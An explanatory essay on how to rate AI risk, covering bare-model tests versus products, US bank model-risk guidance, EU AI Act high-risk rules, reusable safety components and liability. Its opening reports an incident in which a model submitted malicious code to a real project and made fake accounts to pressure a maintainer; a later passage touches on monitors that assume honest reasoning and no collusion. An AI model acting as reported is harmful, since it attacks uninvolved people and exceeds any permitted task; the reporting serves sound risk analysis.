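Two recent tests illustrate how much a surrounding system can add to a model's abilities, although neither is a controlled comparison. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* that it had connected general-purpose language models to a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A conversation with the model would not reveal this ability. However, the test has no baseline, because a model without a body cannot attempt the tasks. It also doesn't separate the model's contribution from that of the software connecting it to the robot.

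The other test took place at AISI in July 2026, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI described the events in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says no harm resulted. Both settings differed from those of an ordinary product, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without matching runs that change one at a time.

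AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Missing context cannot explain this behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument explains why a model may be unable to avoid harm without the relevant facts, but a model that has them may still act badly.

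### What a test of the bare model predicts

Testing the bare model works best for knowledge that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, because every product that contains the model may pass it on unless something blocks it. Finding no dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one, because more computation, better tools or a second model may reveal abilities that the test missed. The hacking exercises suggest that the gap between tested and achievable ability is especially large in cybersecurity.

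Testing models on their own roughly predicts how they will rank at refusing plainly harmful questions once integrated. In both retrieval studies, the models that were safest alone were mostly among the safest when given documents, but Qwen was an exception, so a buyer cannot rely on this pattern for any particular model. Fine-tuning makes the prediction even less reliable because the integrator is no longer using quite the same model.

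Testing a model on its own is a poor guide to whether it will take harmful actions, such as leaking files or changing contracts. A model without access to an email account cannot misuse one, so a perfect score doesn't show what it would do with access. Such tests are also a poor guide to harm that arises when several models split a task, because no single model handles all of it.

Even a perfect test of the model would not help rate the risk of harm that depends on the sender, such as phishing, because the result would be the same whether a marketing department or a fraudster used the model.

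Developers can allow for undiscovered abilities by adding a safety margin, since tools and computing time mostly increase what a model can do. Behaviour is harder to allow for, because integration can make it better or worse. No single correction to the bare scores on the flattery test would have been right for both Opus and Llama 4.

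## Rating each use instead of the model

Tests of a bare model are often a poor guide to its behaviour in a product, so an assessor could rate each use of the model instead of the model itself. American banks have worked roughly this way since 2011 with the statistical models they use to approve loans and estimate losses. The EU's AI Act does something similar for AI systems in fields such as hiring and lending.

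### How banks rate their models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. Under this guidance, a bank kept an inventory of its models and validated each one as thoroughly as its use, materiality and complexity warranted.

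The two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the same basic method. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models makes a bank unsafe or leads it to break the law.

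An accurate model can still be high-risk if a bank misapplies it. A model's inherent risk comes from its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Its materiality depends on how much business relies on its output (exposure) and what the bank uses the output for (purpose). A model that helps a bank manage its financial risks or meet a legal requirement normally counts as more important than one that does neither. The bank then considers inherent risk and materiality together.

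Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, then compare its outputs with what later happened. The bank then monitors the model in case new products, customers or market conditions make it less reliable. Validators need enough independence from the developers to be objective, and enough authority to force changes. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

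The guidance names no tiers. Banks usually create their own, often three, and attach a fixed set of checks to each.

### One model, two entries

Suppose a bank buys access to a language model and uses it for two jobs. Staff use it to draft notes of internal meetings, and the consumer lending department uses it to read applications and recommend approval or refusal. With a three-tier scheme, the bank's inventory might look like this:

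| | Meeting notes | Consumer loans |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | No money depends directly on the notes | $500 million in new loans a year |
| Purpose | Saving staff time | Managing credit risk and complying with lending law |
| Tier | 3 (lowest) | 1 (highest) |
| Checks before use | Staff compare a sample of notes with recordings | Independent validators test the model on past loans, compare it with a simpler credit model and look for unequal treatment of applicants |
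| Checks afterwards | Yearly check that the use hasn't changed | Monthly monitoring, and a new validation if the vendor changes the model |

A single rating for the model would be too strict for the notes or too lax for the loans. With two entries, the bank concentrates its effort where a mistake would do the most harm. If it later wants to use the notes tool to summarise loan applications, the guidance recommends considering a fresh analysis of that use and a review of the existing controls.

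The loan entry also has a measurable result, because borrowers either repay or default, but the bank sees that result only for people it lends to. Validators therefore have to look for the model's wrongful refusals in other ways, such as having loan officers review a sample of refused applications.

Such a refusal may also matter little in the bank's rating. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and it focuses mainly on consequences for the bank. A refused customer may lose a home, even though the bank loses only some interest.

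### The gap for generative AI

The 2026 guidance doesn't cover the language model in either job. It excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the regulators consider both new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of such systems. In the meantime, banks are supposed to rely on their general risk management and governance. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, repeated this position in May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

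This exclusion depends on the type of technology, although the rest of the guidance depends on how a bank uses a model. The guidance covers a traditional statistical model that recommends loans but not a language model that does the same job. A bank could take its loan decisions outside the guidance by switching to a technology that is harder to validate. A sensible bank would still put the language model in its top tier, but the guidance does not require it to.

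### High-risk uses in the EU

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act rates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The rules for models with systemic risk belong to the capability-based part. Under the risk-based part, a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

One way a system can be high-risk under product law is if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Software that determines when a lift's doors can safely close could qualify, but software that only predicts which floor passengers want would not, unless its failure could endanger them.

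The other route is Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The entry on essential services covers judging whether a person is creditworthy, but not detecting financial fraud. The bank's loan tool is therefore high-risk, but its notes tool isn't. A tool that assessed only companies for loans wouldn't be high-risk either, even if it handled far more money, because this entry protects individuals who apply for credit. An American bank would probably put the company loan tool in its top tier.

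Some systems in these areas can be exempt from the category because they pose no significant risk, for example if they only perform a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons before release and register the system. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, notes that a system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, so the loan tool doesn't. Having a loan officer approve every recommendation wouldn't change the tool's category either. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's category depends on its purpose, which human involvement doesn't change.

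The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and secure. After release, it must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. A bank that uses such a system to score people's credit must also first assess the effect on their fundamental rights.

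None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in service on the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that launches its loan tool in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years. Vendors often replace the underlying model, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether that counts as a significant change.

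### When an integrator becomes the provider

Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a loan tool on somebody else's foundation model is the provider of that tool from the start. A company can also become the provider of a system that another company made. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, lists three ways this can happen:

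- it puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

If the bank buys a general office assistant and its lending department starts using it to recommend consumer loan decisions, the bank has changed the assistant's purpose. It then takes on the provider's duties, even if its staff have written no code.

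What counts as a substantial modification is less clear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that AI systems change frequently and notes that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this question.

The original provider must help the new one, including by providing documentation and access for testing, and since the July amendment it can face a fine if it doesn't. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

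A vendor has another reason to rule out high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests the system is suitable for them. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission invited comments on it until 23 July.

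A vendor that excludes lending in all its materials therefore keeps its assistant out of the category and owes no help to a bank that ignores the exclusion. The bank has all the provider's duties, though it probably has the least access to the model. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a vendor that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one.

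### Rules written for models with one task

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026), Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue that many existing rules fit general-purpose models badly because those rules assume a model with one defined task. They give four reasons.

The first is the variety of uses. Models for hiring, credit and tenant screening all help someone make decisions about people, so similar rules on fairness and explanation suit all of them. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which raise different concerns. These uses share little beyond the model's technical features, such as its size and training compute. Wang and colleagues think rules based on those features end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

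General-purpose models are also harder to test. The developer of a credit model can set aside some past loans during training, then count how often the model predicts their outcome correctly. This test has a clear target, covers the kind of applications the model will see, and gives other testers the same result. A model trained to predict missing words has no such target, so testers measure general abilities such as reasoning. Those measurements may be a poor guide to how well the model does a particular job.

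General-purpose models also involve areas of law that earlier systems seldom touched, including defamation and controls on biological weapons, each with its own experts. Finally, more companies share the work, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible. In American product liability law, the maker of a component is usually liable only if the component itself was defective or the maker took a substantial part in integrating it. Courts can apply this rule to a faulty brake because they can tell the brake from the rest of the car. But if an integrator has fine-tuned a model, courts can't easily separate the original model's behaviour from the integrator's changes.

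A 2025 bill in New Mexico required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's output, and it defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content. This requirement suits a credit model that uses income, debt and payment history, because a bank can list those factors, but nobody can give a comparable list for a paragraph from a language model.

Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and consequences rather than the model. They would accept rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort, when rules on use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits of the rules outweigh their harms. A model's ability to help with biological weapons may meet these conditions.

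They cite the example of the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which target one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be at least as risky. The exclusion in the US bank guidance could have a similar effect, since it also depends on the technique.

Rating each use solves part of the testing problem, because it gives validators a specific task to test, which the model alone does not. They can test the loan tool against repayments, though a new prompt or vendor update may change the results. The meeting notes have no single right answer, but little depends on them. Uses such as drafting legal advice are the hardest to rate, because the stakes are high and there is no outcome to count easily.

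### Uses that nobody declares

An inventory contains only the uses that people enter. A loan officer who pastes an application into the notes tool and asks for a summary has made the tool part of a lending decision, but the inventory still lists it in tier 3. The model hasn't changed, so technical monitoring may not catch this. The bank would have to look at what staff type into the tool, or block it from opening loan files.

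The EU category has the same weakness, because providers classify their own systems, subject to supervision by national authorities. The classification depends on the intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Misuse falls outside that purpose by definition, and a fraudster who uses an ordinary chatbot to write phishing emails won't register that use. The provider of a high-risk system must still plan for misuse it can reasonably foresee, but the maker of an ordinary chatbot has no such duty under these rules.

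Legislators departed from this approach in July for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and for child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited selling a system intended to make such material. Whatever the provider intended, it also prohibits selling a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification. This second prohibition makes sense because the harm is serious and the user's stated purpose offers no protection.

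### One flaw in thousands of applications

Even if everyone declared every use and rated it correctly, the ratings could miss a danger that arises when many companies rely on one model. Suppose every lender wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants, and each refused applicant tries two more lenders. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, all three refuse one in 1,000 creditworthy applicants. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, they refuse 100 in 1,000. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so rating each lender's use separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

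A shared flaw can also be too small for any one lender to notice. Suppose a flaw raises the share of loans that default from 2% to 2.5%. A lender with 1,000 loans would expect 25 defaults instead of 20, well within the normal variation from year to year. Across 1,000 such lenders, the flaw would cause 5,000 extra defaults. Someone with figures from all the lenders could find the problem by comparing those that use the model with similar ones that don't.

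The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends that a bank also assess its models together, because shared data, assumptions or methods could make several fail at once. An inventory helps with this if every entry names the underlying model, because the bank can then look up all the affected uses when the vendor announces a flaw. A software firm with a complete list of its libraries could have done the same for the flaw in libwebp. But the guidance doesn't provide for combining inventories from different banks.

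Supervision in the EU is also divided. Under the July amendment, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally supervises a system if the same corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. If another company built the system, a national authority usually supervises it. One flaw in a model could therefore reach authorities in several countries as complaints about unrelated products. The separate duties for models with systemic risk should help, but only if someone traces the complaints back to the model.

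### Validating a model from outside

The bank also has to validate a model it cannot inspect. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data and methods, but still considers it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design and development data. A large bank may be able to negotiate for some of this information or hire an outside validator, but a small lender that buys a language model over the internet probably can't do either.

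The lender can still test the outputs, which works well for common errors, but rare ones are harder to rule out. If the model handles 3,000 representative test applications without a serious error, the lender can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about one in 1,000. At 50,000 applications a year, that allows for up to about 50 serious errors a year. The lender may need to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model. If 1,000 lenders use the same model for similar loans, each has to pay for much the same test, although the vendor could run most of it once for all of them.

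## Rating a component against stated conditions of use

A vendor could run tests once and publish the assumptions behind the results, so that its customers don't have to repeat the tests. Makers of safety-critical parts for cars, factories and aircraft already work this way. A chip maker often finishes a chip before anyone has designed the car that will contain it, so it certifies the chip for stated conditions of use. These are the assumptions about the surrounding system that must be true for the rating to hold. Each integrator then checks whether its own product meets those conditions.

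### A part for a car that doesn't exist yet

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Typical examples are microcontrollers and general-purpose software that many car makers can reuse unchanged. ISO (2018) describes the process in a part of the standard that gives guidance rather than binding requirements. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electronics industry association, explains how to use these parts. The maker does the first four steps and the integrator the last two:

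1. Assume what safety requirements a future vehicle will place on the part, and what surroundings it will have there.
2. Choose a safety level, from A (low risk) to D (serious danger to life), which determines how rigorous the development must be.
3. Develop and test the part to that level, and collect the evidence that it meets the assumed requirements.
4. List the assumed requirements in a safety manual, along with the "assumptions of use", which are conditions the integrator has to fulfil.
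5. Work out the real vehicle's safety requirements, compare them with the assumed ones, and check every assumption of use.
6. If something doesn't match, add safety measures or choose another part.

The maker has to guess in step 2. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* points out that developing everything to level D would let any customer use the part, but at a high cost, even for customers who need only level A. This again assumes the reasonable worst case, but the maker does more engineering work instead of passing on an alarming score.

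The maker's promise holds only if every applicable assumption is true in the finished vehicle. Microchip, for example, requires integrators in a chip safety manual to fulfil all the listed assumptions of use. ZVEI warns that companies easily overlook this work when deciding to buy a ready-made part, and that it may include further tests required by the manual.

A part made for many vehicles has functions that a particular vehicle doesn't need. If the maker removes them for one customer, that customer gets a special version that the original qualification doesn't cover. ZVEI suggests leaving the unneeded code in place and making sure that nothing calls it.

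### One lifting arm on two machines

The same component can need different checks in two similar products, as Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues showed in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. They developed software that moves a wheel loader's arm to a preset position when the driver presses a button. They then reused it in a giant loader that works only on closed construction sites and a small one that also works outside them.

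Some conditions apply to every machine. For instance, the software switches off above a certain speed, which the integrator must set no higher than 20 km/h. The researchers chose 20 km/h for the giant loader and 10 km/h for the small one.

Another condition matters only where the arm has to stop precisely. The maker guarantees that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the target if the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians and the hydraulics to 0.01. The software's command can be off by another 0.01. The giant loader didn't meet this condition but didn't have to, because its work needs little precision and its surroundings are controlled. On the small loader, the researchers used a better sensor and added a code that detects errors in the stored target position.

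Suppose a third manufacturer has a sensor that is accurate only to 0.05 radians. The total error can now reach 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.07 radians. At the end of a three-metre arm, that is 21 centimetres instead of 12. The manufacturer has several choices:

- Change the system by fitting a sensor accurate to 0.02 radians.
- Add a safeguard, such as a separate switch that stops the arm before it can reach anyone.
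- Redo the analysis to find out whether an error of 21 centimetres could hurt anybody in the work this machine does.

It could also change the software, but it would then have to replace some of the maker's evidence with its own.

Settings can cause a mismatch too. The software stops if the arm takes too long to rise, since this can mean hydraulic oil is leaking. The integrator must set the time limit between 1 and 1.2 times what a fully loaded arm needs. That is 10 to 12 seconds on the giant loader and about 5 to 6 on the small one, whose arm is twice as fast. An engineer who copied the giant loader's setting to the small one would let a leak of flammable oil continue twice as long.

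Šljivo and colleagues were demonstrating their own method, and didn't measure whether it prevents accidents. But the conditions in their example are easy to check. A manufacturer can look up a sensor's accuracy or time an arm with a stopwatch.

### Safety manuals and certificates

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains why the standard requires a safety manual with every part claimed to comply. Neither the maker nor the integrator can do the whole assessment alone, because the maker knows how the part can fail, while the integrator knows the rest of the system, the physical surroundings and the resources for maintenance.

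The maker often can't tell whether a failure is dangerous. A valve that sticks shut makes a gas burner safe, but a valve that sticks shut in a reactor's cooling water supply may cause the reactor to overheat. The maker therefore describes each way the part can fail and how often, and the integrator sorts the failures into safe and dangerous ones.

Buyers often look at the certificate instead of the manual. IEC 61508 doesn't require certificates, and anyone can issue one, even without thorough tests. The 61508 Association warns that the figures on a certificate may describe only the best case. The same product in another configuration may not qualify for any safety level. Without the manual, buyers can't tell which conditions the rating depends on, and a CVSS score published without its assumptions has the same problem.

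The failure rates in even a good manual are less precise than they look. The 61508 Association says engineers can predict these rates only to within a factor of ten, and it considers quoting them to two or three decimal places misleading.

### Full, partial or no credit in aviation

The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), voluntary guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, divides the work more explicitly. The FAA still lists it as active. The maker goes through every objective in the aviation software standard and states how much of it the component's own evidence satisfies, under what assumptions, and what remains for the integrator. Three entries might look like this:

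| Objective | Credit | Assumption | Left for the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source code follows the coding rules | Full | Nobody changes the source code | Confirm the assumption |
| Tests cover the component's code | Partial | The integrator uses the same compiler and settings | Test the parts that depend on the aircraft's computer |
| The software works with the aircraft's hardware | None | None | All of the tests |

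An integrator that uses a different compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions for the computer) can't claim the credit in the second row. The table is more useful than a single grade because it shows the integrator which work it can skip.

The FAA accepts a component only after approving a real product that contains it, and it states in the acceptance letter that acceptance is not approval for any other project. The next integrator has to check the assumptions again, but the FAA doesn't have to review the component's evidence again if the component hasn't changed and no new concerns arise.

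The maker also has to keep a list of every company that buys or uses the component, and all of them have to share reports of problems in service. The people responding to the libwebp flaw had no such list.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its two guidance units, which measured its position and movement, ran almost the same software as the older Ariane 4's. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to one line of reasoning that had been correct for the Ariane 4.

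The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. During development, engineers had found seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload. They believed these three either were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

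About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the number became too large and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, with identical software, did the same a twentieth of a second later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned sharply and air pressure tore it apart.

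Ariane 5 didn't need the function that failed. On earlier rockets, it let controllers restart a countdown quickly after a late interruption, which they did once, in 1989. The engineers kept it running after lift-off on Ariane 5 because they preferred not to change software that worked.

Nobody could compare the unit's operating limits with Ariane 5's flight path, because the unit's specification didn't state the limits and the project partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the requirements. The Inquiry Board concluded that declaring the limits would have revealed the mismatch, and said that such a declaration should be mandatory for every device a mission depends on.

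But writing an assumption down somewhere isn't enough. Partners at several levels had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but that decision got lost in a mass of documents. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but the engineers considered the units already qualified and replaced them with a simulation in the full system tests. The specification made things worse by requiring a unit to shut down after any such error instead of continuing with its best estimate.

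### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues consider "upstream" tests of foundation models related to this kind of analysis. In "downstream" safety work, the right protection depends on where people will use the finished system. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way for maintenance workers to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach it.

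They are sceptical about rating parts out of context, even simple ones. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car maker might put a motor in each wheel, use one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one motor or two. If a single rear motor stops, the car loses power, but if one of two stops, the car may pull to one side. The analysts had to consider all these arrangements, which was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model can be used in far more arrangements than a motor.

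McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers tell integrators the general ways a model can fail, and that integrators work out what those failures would look like in their own setting. For example, a model may perform worse on data that differ from its training data. The maker of a self-driving car trained in France would then ask whether German road signs look the same, mean the same and are large enough to recognise at the same distance. McDermid and colleagues call this idea speculative for general-purpose models, and nobody has shown that developers can produce a list of failures that covers most uses.

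They also propose dividing the safety case into modules. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer would write the module on the general-purpose model, while other modules would cover its adaptation to one purpose, the whole system and the ethical trade-offs. An integrator could then replace the module on its own system without repeating the developer's work.

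A rater still needs to check what the modules have in common. If a product uses one model to do a task and a second copy of it to catch mistakes, both may fail on the same input. Ariane 5's backup unit failed this way because it ran the same software as the main unit. Two different models may also have similar weaknesses if their developers trained them on the same data.

### Assumptions that an integrator can check

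*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) applies the same principle to single-purpose machine-learning models, such as those that recognise pedestrians. Engineers develop a model under assumptions about the system and its surroundings. If those assumptions are false in operation, the model may not behave as it did in tests.

AI companies are less explicit about their assumptions. In their review of twelve safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave one company 50% for stating the assumptions behind its safeguards. The company acknowledged that its safety cases would depend on many assumptions but left the details to other documents. For systems that monitor a model automatically, the reviewers suggest that a company might need to state several assumptions, including that the model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers and that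 the monitor and the model don't collude.

An integrator can measure a sensor but has almost no way to check whether a model's written reasoning is honest, so the developer has to test assumptions like this itself. The conditions it gives to integrators should cover things they control, such as the model's tools, the documents it reads, its computing budget and the people who check its work. Earlier experiments showed that changing the documents or the computing budget can greatly alter what a model does.

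Suppose a developer tells customers that its model summarised 2,000 hospital discharge letters and left a prescribed drug out of three of the summaries. The letters were in English and no longer than 20 pages, and the model was given no other documents. A software firm wants to use the model in Dutch hospitals. The firm can see that the language doesn't match, and it has much the same choices as the loader manufacturer: it can switch to a model tested in Dutch, have a pharmacist compare every summary with the original list of drugs, or run its own test of the model on Dutch letters.

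The result would also apply only to the version the developer tested. The FAA lets integrators rely on earlier acceptance only if the component hasn't changed, and a model its vendor updates every month wouldn't qualify. The firm would need access to a fixed version or have to repeat its tests after each update.

### What EU law requires developers to disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which overlap only partly with the 61508 Association's checklist for safety manuals.

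| What an integrator needs to know | Safety manual under IEC 61508 | Annex XII of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the component is for | Intended safety applications | Intended tasks, suitable kinds of AI system and acceptable uses |
| How to connect it | Installation and operating instructions | Tools and instructions for integration; format and maximum size of inputs and outputs |
| How it fails, and how often | Each kind of failure and its rate | No specific item |
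| What protection to add | External checks, restrictions on use and maintenance | No specific item |
| How to report a failure | Contact details and procedure | No specific item |
| How the maker built it | Description or technical specification | Architecture, number of parameters, and type and origin of the training data |

A firm that received only the listed items would know how to connect the model and roughly what its developer meant it for, but not how often the model omits a drug from a summary. The general duty to explain limitations could fill this gap, but a developer might satisfy that duty by saying only that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

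Developers of models with systemic risk must also give the authorities detailed documentation of their test results, but Annex XII doesn't include these results. Some developers publish results anyway. OpenAI's "system cards," for instance, describe how its models did in safety tests. These results are most useful for comparing models and finding general weaknesses, but a hospital's supplier still needs results for discharge letters.

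Developers of models with freely licensed, public weights don't have to provide this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Integrators can examine a model with public weights more closely than one they reach over the internet, but they can't tell from the weights alone how it will behave, so a small firm may learn less about a free model than about one it pays for.

### Who pays when the parts don't fit

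Product liability gives component makers and integrators a financial reason to get the conditions of use right. American courts often take the component-parts doctrine from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. The doctrine protects a company that sells a sound component to somebody who misuses it, unless the seller was substantially involved in the integration that made the product defective.

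DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants, and warned that it didn't make the material for medical use. The implants broke down in patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996. The warning had put responsibility on Vitek as the integrator, as a condition of use should, but Vitek had no money left to compensate anyone.

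A federal judge in Florida has also applied the doctrine to language models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025, the judge let her claims against Google as a component maker proceed, because she had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the service. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

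The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, both as a product and as a component of another product. An injured person can claim full compensation without proving negligence. They can claim it from the product's manufacturer, and also from the component's maker if a defect in the component made the product defective. The two companies can then argue about how to share the cost. The component's maker isn't liable if the fault lay in the design of the larger product or in instructions from its manufacturer.

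Suppose the model leaves a drug out of a Dutch summary and a patient is injured. The patient can sue the firm that built the summary tool. The model's developer would point to its tests on English letters and blame the tool's design. But courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so a developer that advertised the model as fluent in 50 languages couldn't safely rely on a line about English in its manual. The same rule discourages developers from listing conditions so narrow that no customer could meet them.

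The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. If a bank's model wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person would have to claim under another law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Volunteers who maintain an image library are therefore not liable under it, but a company that puts the library in a commercial product can be liable for the library's defects.

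### When nobody checks the conditions

Conditions of use work when an integrator wants its product to be safe but lacks information. They can also protect against attackers if an honest integrator stands between the component and the attackers. For example, a warning that an image library is safe only with trusted files gives a website's owner a reason to isolate the program that reads uploads, even though it won't stop anyone from making a malicious picture.

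Stated conditions of use won't stop an integrator who intends harm, such as a fraudster who builds a phishing service even though the model's terms prohibit it. Detailed conditions may even help attackers, since a list of situations in which a model's safeguards fail shows them where to start. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep some of these details from the public, although honest integrators need them.

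A model's behaviour is also much harder to specify than a mechanical part's. The lifting-arm software accepts angles from 0 to 3 radians and switches off if it receives anything else. A language model accepts almost any text, and no similar boundary separates the requests it handles reliably from those it doesn't. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours, while attempts to get past a model's safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time in some tests. Whether that success rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used.

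If a developer tested a component the way the small lender tested its loan model, it would need about three million representative requests without a failure to confirm a failure rate below one in a million. The result would be weak evidence of the failure rate for a customer whose requests were different. Developers can make testing easier by offering a narrower product, such as one that accepts only discharge letters and returns only a list of drugs, but then they are rating something much closer to a finished system.

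Someone also has to check that integrators meet the conditions. In aviation the FAA does this before it approves an aircraft, and car makers employ assessors because they face large claims if a part fails. A developer that serves a model from its own computers could ask customers in high-stakes fields to complete a similar checklist before giving them access. Once it publishes the weights, it can't require anything of people it doesn't know. Hospitals may still follow the documentation carefully, but for the gravest misuse the developer has to assume before release that someone will ignore all the conditions.

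## Estimating harm across many possible uses

A developer who expects some people to ignore every condition of use can still try to estimate how much harm those people will do. Although nobody can list everything that strangers might build with a published model, an assessor can group the harmful uses into a smaller number of routes to harm, such as locking a company's files and demanding a ransom, and study each one separately.

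### Turning a route into a number

A scenario model splits one route to harm into steps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives an example with six parts, in which criminals attack large companies. The first two parts are the number of criminals and the number of attempts each makes in a year. The next three are the chances of completing successive steps of the attack, and the last is the damage from a successful attack. Multiplying them applies the general risk formula to a single kind of misuse:

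Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts each × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, or 200 in total, and each success costs the victim $50 million. To succeed, a gang has to get into the network, spread through it and lock the files. If the chances of completing these steps are 20%, 25% and 20%, the chance of completing all three is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 1%. The gangs succeed twice a year and do $100 million of damage.

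A developer then releases a component that raises the chance of getting in from 20% to 30%. The overall chance of success rises to 1.5%, so the gangs succeed three times a year and do $150 million of damage, $50 million more than they did without the component.

When estimating the chance of each step, an assessor has to assume that the gang completed the earlier ones. A gang skilled enough to break in is probably also better than average at spreading through the network, so an assessor who used the average gang's chance of spreading would get too low an estimate.

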